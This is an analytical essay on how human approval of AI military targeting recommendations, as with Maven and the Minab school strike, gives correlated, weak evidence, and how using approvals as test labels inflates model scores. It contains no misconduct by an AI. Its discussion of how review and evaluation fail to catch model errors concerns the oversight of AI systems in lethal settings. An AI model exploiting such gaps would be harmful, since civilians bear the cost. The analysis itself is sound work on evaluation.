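Adding readers averages out their individual errors, so a large panel is almost always right when the image is accurate and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. More doctors would not correct that error, but a second test might.

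A larger panel can be less accurate than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that their theorem no longer guarantees an improvement when people's accuracy rises further above 50% on easy problems than it falls below 50% on hard ones. Suppose 20% of images are misleading, and each analyst reads those correctly 45% of the time and the rest 95% of the time. One analyst is right in 85% of cases, but a very large panel is right in only 80%. On a misleading image, the majority outvotes the 45% of analysts who read it correctly, and a record of only the panel's verdict omits their objections.

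### Circular reporting

Shared evidence is harder to notice in written reports than in a single image, because analysts may not know that two reports have the same origin. In circular reporting, one source's claim reaches an analyst by two routes and looks like corroboration.

According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on intelligence before the Iraq war, the United States had received reports from a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In November 2002, a French official told American officials that France also had information about such an attempt and believed it. The following March, the United States learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents that the United States had given to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That week the agency announced that the documents were not authentic. France's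 agreement had added very little because it depended on the same forgeries.

Official standards address part of this problem. The US Army's 2006 manual on human intelligence, FM 2-22.3, reserves its highest credibility rating, "confirmed", for information that other independent sources confirm. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and lists the information's age as a factor to consider. Analysts can apply these rules only if they can trace where and when each claim originated.

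Relying on a shared database makes it harder to check a target independently. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Thomas Pickering, the US official who explained the error to Beijing, said that none of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location. One review had checked the target's coordinates only against information entered in the database by the analyst who prepared them, which Pickering called circular. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World's coverage of the Iran war.

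An approval can become evidence for a later recommendation of the same target. Suppose an analyst accepts a recommendation that labels a building a barracks, and a clerk updates the database entry to "barracks, confirmed 2026". A year later, the model uses that entry to recommend the building again, and another analyst checks the recommendation against the same entry. The new date makes the claim look recent, although nobody has looked at the building since the original observation. If the entry also kept the date and source of that observation, the second analyst could see how old the evidence is.

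### Models trained on analysts' past decisions

An analyst and a model can share a source of error even when the image is new and sharp. If developers trained the model on the same analysts' earlier decisions, it may have learned their habitual errors along with their skill.

Suppose a training school teaches analysts to identify launchers by looking for a long vehicle beside a freshly dug earth bank. The rule works well until the analysts are assigned to a farming region, where tankers park beside irrigation banks. They label hundreds of these tankers as launchers, and developers train a model on the labels. When a new tanker appears, the model flags it, and an analyst from the same school who can't see the recommendation also labels it a launcher. Both judgments follow from the same bad rule, though a tester would count them as two separate readings of a clear image.

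Careless mistakes are less of a problem than shared ones. If one analyst in twenty mislabels a tanker because she is tired, the other nineteen get it right, and a model trained on all their labels mostly learns the correct answer. But if all twenty follow the same bad rule, no correct labels offset the error. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error.

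A model does not necessarily copy all of its labellers' mistakes. Google's early Maven models found vehicles that expert labellers had missed, which would be unlikely if the models had learned to overlook the same things. People can also pick up mistakes from software. The students in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making the software's mistakes after its suggestions had stopped. After several rounds of retraining and daily use, an analyst and a model could make the same mistakes without anyone knowing which had made them first. Comparing their answers with each other would not reveal these shared mistakes, but comparing them with the answers of analysts who had different training, or with troops' inspections of vehicles on the ground, might.

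### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor, so the account below relies largely on press reports that cite unnamed officials. These reports do not establish what part AI played in selecting the school.

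The building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall was built to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report.

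Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. If they all started from the same database entry, their agreement was weak evidence that the entry was right. A model that took the building's use from that entry would have given the same result.

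The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the wall had gone up and the football pitch had appeared. If so, the images already showed signs of a school, and the main problem may have been the database entry, which could have led reviewers to see a military building anyway. An analyst who looked at the same images without the entry might have done better, so hiding a prior answer from reviewers can help when that answer is misleading.

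Accounts of AI's role conflict. Albergotti's sources blamed people, and he reports that the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site and compressed timelines.

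Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets, according to 凤凰网, while a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound, they were relying on a check the software may never have made.

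None of these accounts shows that a model picked out the school and an analyst then approved its recommendation. Minab therefore cannot be used to estimate how often analysts defer to software, but it does show how an error in a shared record can survive repeated review.

The number of articles about the strike also overstates the number of sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN, The Decoder relays the Los Angeles Times, and Chennamkulath relays Bloomberg. All three describe changes that a person or tool had recorded but that never reached the main database. A reader cannot tell whether the original reporters spoke to the same officials.

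Shared evidence explains only part of what went wrong. According to CNN reporting recounted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" at the start of the war. Evidence from outside the database was also easy to find, since the school had a website, was active on social media, and appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now hope for an automated check against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check could help because those services do not depend on the military's record.

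Evidence gathered after a strike can also correct the record. Cohen reported that within a week, the first two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, leaders had not ordered the usual third stage, a review of all relevant imagery and other intelligence. One US official told him that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. Until someone establishes what a building was and corrects the entry, later reviewers and models may keep relying on the error.

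### What a separate source adds

The Minab reports also support the best argument for counting approvals as independent labels, which is that an analyst who has seen a recommendation can still add information by consulting a source the model lacked. An analyst who had seen the target entry could still have found that it was wrong by searching for the school's website.

Two analysts each approve the same recommendation from the software in the earlier example, which is right 82% of the time. The first analyst re-reads the satellite image with the software's box on it. At best, if the box doesn't influence her, her approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which raises the chance that the target is real from 82% to 89%.

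The second analyst also sees the box, but she asks for a new drone pass with a thermal camera. Suppose the footage looks like a launcher in 85% of cases where the vehicle is one and in 5% of cases where it isn't, whether or not the satellite image was misleading. Suppose too that in one review in ten she accepts the recommendation without waiting for the footage. She then approves 86.5% of correct recommendations and 14.5% of wrong ones. Since she is about 6 times as likely to approve a correct recommendation as a wrong one, her approval raises the chance that the target is real to 96%. She would have to accept recommendations without the footage in about half of her reviews before her approval was as weak as the first analyst's at its best.

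A developer who used the second analyst's approvals as labels would also count far fewer of the model's mistakes as successes. This advantage depends on the drone footage failing for different reasons than the satellite image. A painted plywood decoy may look real in a satellite image but cold on a thermal camera. A decoy with a heater inside may look real on both, in which case the 5% figure would be far too low. The source must also contain evidence of whether the recommendation is right. A business directory could reveal a school in a town, but it wouldn't show whether a vehicle in the desert was a launcher or a tanker.

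The way an analyst asks for new evidence can also bias it. If she asks the drone crew to "confirm launcher" and they write back "launcher confirmed" after a glance at the screen, they may only be repeating the model's recommendation. Asking them to describe whatever is at the coordinates gives them less to repeat.

If a log stored which sources each analyst opened before deciding, a tester could separate approvals that might rest on new evidence from those that could not. Comparing the two groups could be misleading, because analysts may ask for another drone pass mainly when they already have doubts, so the approvals with a second source could come from the hardest cases. An analyst might also open the footage without watching it, which the log would not show.

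## Testing a model against labels its own suggestions shaped

Developers usually test a model by comparing its answers with a set of labels that stand in for the truth. If those labels are approvals of the model's own suggestions, its score depends partly on how often people accepted whatever it suggested. Researchers have measured this effect by scoring the same model against two sets of labels, one from people who saw its suggestions and one from people who didn't.

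### The same model on two answer keys

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers marked which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the screen. A label entered the answer key if at least three of the five annotators chose it.

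Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The researchers scored GPT-4 with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model gave. The formula is

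F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on the key from unaided annotators and 0.79 on the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the test with its suggestions. Neither model had changed.

Careless work doesn't explain the rise. Annotators got about 12% of the hidden test questions wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who saw suggestions spent no less time per quote than the others, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They were also more confident that they had understood the task. The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. By majority vote, unaided annotators found four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while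 those who had seen GPT-4's list found 19.

The size of the effect may not carry over to targeting. The task was subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and none of them were hired as experts. Two readers can reasonably interpret a remark about vaccines differently, but whether a vehicle is a launcher has only one correct answer. There was also no ground truth, so neither 0.47 nor 0.79 measures GPT-4's real accuracy.

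Some of the increase could reflect better labels, because a suggestion might draw attention to things people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, compared routine annotations with an expert's later decisions. The labels annotators assigned were nearly always right, but for most attributes they missed many of the labels that applied, often about half. The comparison covered only a subset chosen for disagreements, so it exaggerates how much annotators miss overall. Annotators also recorded their own answers before they saw the model's, which gave the project unassisted labels to test against.

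### Trained annotators and physicians

An older experiment, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used trained people and checked whether the assisted labels were any better. It studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The five annotators were students with two months of training and five months of experience on a similar project. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two others corrected parser output, one from Turbo and the other from RBG, without being told its source. Reviewers had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, so they could not approve an answer by doing nothing.

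| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis, reviewed by another student | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a student | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a student | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the students' own key, but each beat the other on the key made from its own output. Anyone using one of those keys to choose between them would have picked the parser that drafted it. Each parser also scored higher on the other's key than on the students' key, which suggests that reviewers had accepted answers both parsers gave.

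For each sentence, a student who had not worked on it then ranked the competing answers without knowing their source. Where the keys differed, these judges preferred the students' own analysis to the corrected parser output 57% to 64% of the time. So the parsers scored higher against the corrected keys, even though those keys were somewhat worse as labels. But when both parsers had given the same answer, the judges had little or no preference, so some of the shared answers that reviewers accepted were probably as good as the students' own.

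Physicians' labels show a similar gap. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* (Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues, 2026) tested software that outlines air spaces in the skull on CT scans. The software's Dice score, which is F1 applied to the small blocks of volume inside each outline, was 0.93 to 0.97 on scans where experts had corrected its outlines, but 0.81 to 0.85 where experts had drawn their own. The two sets contained different scans, so anchoring may not account for the whole gap.

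Two experts who independently outlined the air cells behind the ear had a Dice score of 0.80 with each other, while the software scored at least 0.95 on the corrected scans. When a model agrees with its labels much more closely than experts agree among themselves, a tester has good reason to suspect that the labels depend on the model. Correcting the outlines took over 80% less time than drawing them, so hospitals will want to keep correcting them.

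### When a better model scores lower

Using analyst approvals as the answer key inflates some models' scores more than others, which makes the inflation more serious. It favours the model whose recommendations the analysts were reviewing, and the bias can be strong enough to rank that model above a perfect one.

Suppose the software flags 500 vehicles as launchers and is right about 400 of them. At the deference rate of 0.9 used in the earlier table, analysts approve 99% of the right recommendations and 92% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 396 right recommendations and 92 wrong ones, or 488 in total. If these approvals are used as labels, the software scores 97.6%, although only 80% of its recommendations are right.

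Developers then build a replacement that never makes a mistake, and test it on the same 500 images, which show 400 launchers and 100 other vehicles. Its answers match the record on the 396 launchers that analysts approved and the eight other vehicles that they rejected, for a score of 404 out of 500, or 80.8%. Its remaining 96 answers are also correct but count as errors, because analysts had approved 92 of the other vehicles as launchers and rejected four real launchers. The developers would conclude that they had made the software much worse.

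The next table adds a model that corrects half of the old software's mistakes and changes nothing else. As before, analysts who judge for themselves approve 90% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones.

| Model | True accuracy on the 500 vehicles | Score if analysts never defer | Score at a deference rate of 0.5 | Score at a deference rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 80% | 76% | 88% | 97.6% |
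| Half of the mistakes corrected | 90% | 82% | 86% | 89.2% |
| Perfect replacement | 100% | 88% | 84% | 80.8% |

The order of the models reverses when analysts approve more than half of the wrong recommendations. The radiologists who left 52% of wrong first readings uncorrected would be slightly past that threshold. A new model gains a point over the old one for each mistake it corrects that analysts had rejected, and loses a point for each one they had approved. The number of right recommendations they approved doesn't affect the order, because all three models give the same answer on those. With these analysts, the reversal comes at a deference rate of 0.375.

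Comparing approval rates in live use avoids the reversal but makes the models hard to tell apart. The perfect model would recommend only the 400 real launchers, and analysts would approve 99% of them, compared with 97.6% of the old software's recommendations. A 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy would produce a 1.4-point difference in the approval rate.

Search-engine researchers face the same problem when they use a language model to decide which documents are relevant to a query. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that an answer key sets a ceiling, because no system can score higher than one that reproduces the key exactly. If a system corrects a mistake in the key, the correction counts as an error, so a newer and better model will tend to score below the model that wrote the key. Human keys also set a ceiling, which is why the perfect model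 in the table scores 88%, but an independent analyst's mistakes don't systematically favour the old software.

Soboroff makes an exception for a key whose author has relevant information that the tested systems lack. The analyst in the earlier example who ordered a new drone pass had such information. She approved 86.5% of right recommendations and 14.5% of wrong ones. On a key made of her approvals, the old software would score about 72% and the perfect replacement about 86%, so the better model would rank higher even though she had seen the old software's recommendations.

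### Targets that never receive a label

Analysts can approve or reject only what the software shows them. Suppose there were 600 launchers in the area, and the software found 400. Its true recall is 400/600, or 67%, but the other 200 launchers are not in the approval record. A tester who treats the 488 approved vehicles as the full list of launchers will calculate a recall of 100%, because the software flagged all of them.

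Now suppose a replacement finds the same 400 launchers and 150 of the 200 that the old software missed, with no false alarms. Nobody has labelled those 150 vehicles, so the tester has to decide how to count them. Search-engine tests usually assume that a document nobody has judged is not relevant, as Soboroff explains. If the tester likewise counts unlabelled vehicles as "not a launcher", the replacement looks far worse than the old software.

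| Measure | Old software, against the truth | Old software, against approvals | Replacement, against the truth | Replacement, against approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 97.6% | 100% | 72% |
| Recall | 67% | 100% | 92% | 81% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Leaving the 150 vehicles out of the test would raise the replacement's precision to 99%, but the replacement would get no credit for any launchers among them. Somebody has to look at the vehicles to find out whether they are launchers. Estimating how many launchers both models missed also requires searching images that neither model flagged.

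Ynetnews reports that, according to its sources, an Israeli intelligence unit checked a random sample of predictions by Lavender, a system that marked people as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and concluded that it was 90% accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims about such systems. If the account is right, the sample could show what share of the marked people were members, but not how many members Lavender had missed. A random sample is still a better basis for the 90% figure than a count of approvals, provided that the people checking it did not simply defer to the system.

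### Incorporation bias, verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers judge a new test against a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Incorporation bias arises when the new test's result forms part of that standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of research on police drug tests, gives the example of testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers need surgery. If the reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, and the surgeons looked at the X-ray before they decided, the X-ray will seem more accurate than it is.

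A related problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when the person interpreting the reference standard already knows the result of the index test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a positive result may lead readers to search the reference images more carefully for disease. Analyst approvals can suffer from incorporation bias, when the analyst defers to the software and its answer becomes the reference answer, and from diagnostic review bias, when she examines the picture but leans towards the label on the screen.

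Hiding the software's answer removes these two biases, but not the errors that come from shared evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the software had analysed. The review found no case where the software's output had influenced that reading, but the dentist and the software would both miss any disease the X-ray didn't show. In one series of teeth examined after death, a single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed.

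Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a commercial product that detected 92.3% of lesions, measured against two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, the same family of software detected 47.9% of diseased teeth, measured against three-dimensional scans that specialists had read without seeing the software's answer. The studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

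Missing labels cause verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, this bias occurs when only some patients receive the reference test, and those who are positive on the test being evaluated are more likely to get it. Leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity, the medical term for recall, look too high. It makes specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, look too low. The approval record is an extreme case because it contains only vehicles that the software flagged, so measured sensitivity is 100% and measured specificity is zero. Finding a few missed launchers by chance would not help much. If analysts came across 20 of the 200 missed launchers, and the tester also knew which 400 recommendations were right, recall would appear to be 400/420, or 95%.

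*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the more general case in which an earlier human decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges may have based their decisions on information missing from the data.

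Selection happens at least twice in targeting. The software decides which vehicles analysts review, and analysts and commanders then decide which of those to strike or inspect. Striking or inspecting a vehicle may be the only way to learn what it really was. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method that uses differences between human decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges. Differences between strict and lenient analysts might help with the second selection, but they can't help with the first, because no analyst reviewed the vehicles the software didn't flag.

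In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains what such data can still establish, using the example of a company that made small loans. If a new model would refuse a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record shows whether the refusal would have been right. If the model would approve a loan that the officer had refused, there is no repayment record. A tester can then only calculate a range for the model's performance, by assuming first that all such borrowers would default and then that all would repay. Applied to the replacement that found 150 unlabelled launchers, this method would put its precision somewhere between 400/550, or 73%, and 100%. Even that range requires knowing whether the first 400 recommendations were correct, which approvals do not establish.

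A model can perform well on labelled cases and worse than guesswork on others. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the arteries. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher risk score to a patient who had the problem than to one who did not. Guesswork would score 0.5 on this measure. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the invasive test, but 0.38 to 0.48 among those who did not.

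Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way doctors chose patients for the invasive test. Someone with a normal electrocardiogram tended to be tested only if other signs were alarming, so among tested patients a normal reading often went with disease. The models could learn that link, which did not hold for untested patients. For those patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, serious heart trouble within 30 days, and this change could account for some of the drop. But the way patients were selected also distorted the model's predictions in a simulation that used the same outcome throughout.

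The same thing could happen with launchers. Suppose analysts pursue a faint shape in an image only when an intercepted radio message also points to a launcher there. Most labelled faint shapes will then be real launchers. A model given only the images may learn to treat faintness as a sign of a launcher, and it will do well on the labelled cases. Across the rest of the desert, where no radio message points to a launcher, most faint shapes will be rocks, which the model may mistake for launchers.

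### Reading a change in the agreement rate

Developers can still use the agreement rate to detect that something has changed. If analysts approved 97.6% of recommendations for months and only 85% in the week after a software update, the developers should find out why. The new version may make more mistakes, but the drop may also be due to a different screen layout, or to the analysts having moved to a new region or heard about a bad strike.

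At a deference rate of 0.9, the analysts in the example would approve 92% of recommendations even if all of them were wrong. A fall to 85% therefore means that the analysts' behaviour has changed, whatever has happened to the software. The developers can investigate by running the old and new versions on the same images and asking analysts to examine the cases where the answers differ. D'Amour points out that a model can be rerun on past cases, but nobody can find out what an officer would have decided on the same case under different conditions.

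Smaller drops in accuracy are easier to see in rejections than in approvals. In the earlier example, where decoys cut the share of correct recommendations from 80% to 50%, the analysts' approval rate hardly changed, but their rejections nearly doubled, from 12 to about 22 in every 500 recommendations. Breaking rejections down by object type, region and weather could also show where to look first. A steady rejection rate is much less informative, because more mistakes by the software and more deference by the analysts can cancel each other out.

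The agreement rate gives only a rough estimate of the software's accuracy. With these analysts, the agreement rate equals 0.92 + 0.07 × accuracy, so a rate of 97.6% implies an accuracy of 80%. Agreement therefore rises only seven percentage points, from 92% to 99%, between software that is always wrong and software that is always right. Even if a tester knew exactly how often the analysts approved right and wrong recommendations, chance variation in 500 reviews would leave a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on the accuracy, compared with about five for analysts who never defer.

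## Several approvals of one suggestion, and approvals as training data

If the people running a programme don't trust a single approval, they can ask more analysts to review the same recommendation. The extra approvals may be strong evidence if the analysts agree because of what the image shows, but almost none if they agree because they all saw the machine's recommendation on the screen.

### What three approvals are worth

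In the earlier example, the software is right 80% of the time, and analysts who judge for themselves approve 90% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. If three such analysts judge independently and all approve, each approval multiplies the odds that the target is real by 4.5. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 365 to 1 (4 × 4.5³), a probability of 99.7%.

If each analyst defers in 90% of reviews, an approval multiplies the odds that the target is real by only 0.99/0.92. Three approvals then raise the chance that it is real from 80% to 83.3%, provided that each analyst defers independently of the others. But analysts may well defer on the same recommendations, because the picture is blurred or the whole shift is in a hurry. If all three always defer together, they all approve a right recommendation with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³ and a wrong one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2³.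 The ratio is 1.08, so three approvals raise the chance that the target is real to 81.2%, compared with 81.1% after a single approval.

Many labelling projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which can make matters worse.

| Three analysts | Chance that a target is real if all three approve | Wrong recommendations that a majority approves | Right recommendations that a majority approves |
|---|---|---|---|
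| Never defer | 99.7% | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Defer in 90% of reviews, separately | 83.3% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Defer in 90% of reviews, on the same items | 81.2% | 91.0% | 99.7% |

A majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely. When analysts judge for themselves, each approves a wrong recommendation 20% of the time, and voting halves that rate. When they defer to the machine in 90% of reviews, independently of one another, each approves a wrong recommendation 92% of the time, and voting raises the rate to 98% because a lone analyst who catches a mistake is outvoted. A target approved by a majority of these analysts is real 80.3% of the time, slightly less often than one approved by a single analyst.

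Letting one rejection block a recommendation works better here than a majority vote. Out of 200 wrong recommendations, one deferential analyst catches 16 and a majority vote of three such analysts catches about four. Requiring all three to approve catches 44, but also blocks 24 of the 800 right recommendations. A single analyst who never deferred would catch 160 of the wrong ones, but would also reject 80 of the right ones.

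Agreement is much stronger evidence when nobody has seen another answer. The blind death-certificate coders in Harris's account were right 98.5% of the time when all three agreed, against just under 80% when only two did. The first figure is high partly because the coders were good, with a yearly error rate of only about 3%. All three agreed in about 90% of cases, so in 1982 the National Center for Health Statistics switched to two blind coders and used a third only to settle disagreements. Harris's figures imply that when two blind coders agree, their code is right about 98% of the time.

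This pattern reverses when analysts defer on the same items. If two approve and the third rejects, all three must have judged for themselves, and the target is real 91% of the time. If all three approve, they were probably deferring, and the target is real only 81% of the time, so a commander would be wrong to trust unanimous targets more than disputed ones.

Harris's coders also chose from a long list of codes, so two coders who made unrelated mistakes would rarely pick the same wrong code. An analyst who can only approve or reject a recommendation has one possible wrong answer about a tanker, so any two analysts who are wrong about it will agree. Asking analysts to name the object from a list would make their agreement more informative, even if they could still see the recommendation.

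### The effective number of labels

Statisticians express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of labels. *n* labels whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If each label is wrong with probability *p*, the variance of one error is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of two is *r* times that. Averaging *n* labels gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent labels whose average would vary by the same amount.

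When analysts defer together on 90% of items, their errors on wrong recommendations have a correlation, *r*, of 0.78. Three such analysts are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2 independent analysts. Ten are worth 1.24, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/*r*, or 1.28. Repeated queries to one language model are limited in the same way. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the most correlated model were worth 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were worth 1.123.

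Different models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

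More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models that judged which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for a group of ten weaker model-and-prompt combinations. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and the weaker group to 3.5 to 3.75. Even so, the majority vote of the leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the weaker group, with ties counted as wrong.

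The effective number therefore doesn't measure how accurate the labels are. Analysts who defer separately have uncorrelated errors among wrong recommendations, so the formula counts three of them as three independent analysts, even though each judges wrong recommendations very poorly. A tester who calculated *r* over right and wrong recommendations together would get 0.85 for the same analysts, because nearly all of their errors occur where the software was wrong. Anyone who reports an effective number should say which items it covers.

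Ignoring the correlation can also create false confidence that one system is better than another. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant in a test that counted every vote separately but not in one that counted each item once.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

A tester without ground truth might try to estimate the analysts' accuracy from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records, where several doctors take a history and nobody knows the true answer.

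The principle is easiest to see with three labellers who are equally accurate and a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally common. If each is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, any two agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 68% of items, *a* must be 0.8, assuming they do better than guessing. The full method lets each labeller have different error rates for each true answer, and works as follows:

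1. Guess the true answer for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate how common each answer is and how often each labeller gives each response when that answer is true.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each item by its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

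For three labellers who give the responses *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, step 3 is

P(*T* = *k* | *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × θ₃(*k*, *y*₃),

where π(*k*) is how common answer *k* is, and θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) is the chance that the first labeller responds *y*₁ when the truth is *k*.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two mediocre labellers assign an item to category 1. They choose that category for 75% and 65% of the items that belong to it, but also for 40% and 30% of category 2 items. A third labeller, who correctly labels 90% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items, chooses category 2. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975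 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability that the item belongs to category 1 is 11%.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when its assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three labellers who made more mistakes on one category than on the other. Majority voting was right 79.4% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method was right 88.1% of the time.

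The method relies on labellers' errors being independent given the true answer, and shared deference violates that assumption. If the three analysts defer together on 90% of 1,000 recommendations, about 958 recommendations get three approvals, 21 get two, 10 get one and 10 get none. With unlimited data in these proportions, the method would give the following results.

| | Truth | Dawid and Skene's estimate |
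|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 80% | 97.7% |
| Right recommendations that an analyst approves | 99% | 99.4% |
| Wrong recommendations that an analyst approves | 92% | 23.9% |
| An analyst's overall accuracy | 80.8% | 98.8% |
| Chance that a target is real if all three approve | 81.2% | over 99.9% |

Of the 200 wrong recommendations, the analysts approved 180 without judging them. In the record, those 180 look the same as right recommendations that everyone approved, so the method counts them as right. It then estimates the false-approval rate from the few recommendations that drew rejections, which are the ones the analysts had judged for themselves. The resulting rate applies only when the analysts are not deferring, but the method treats it as their overall rate.

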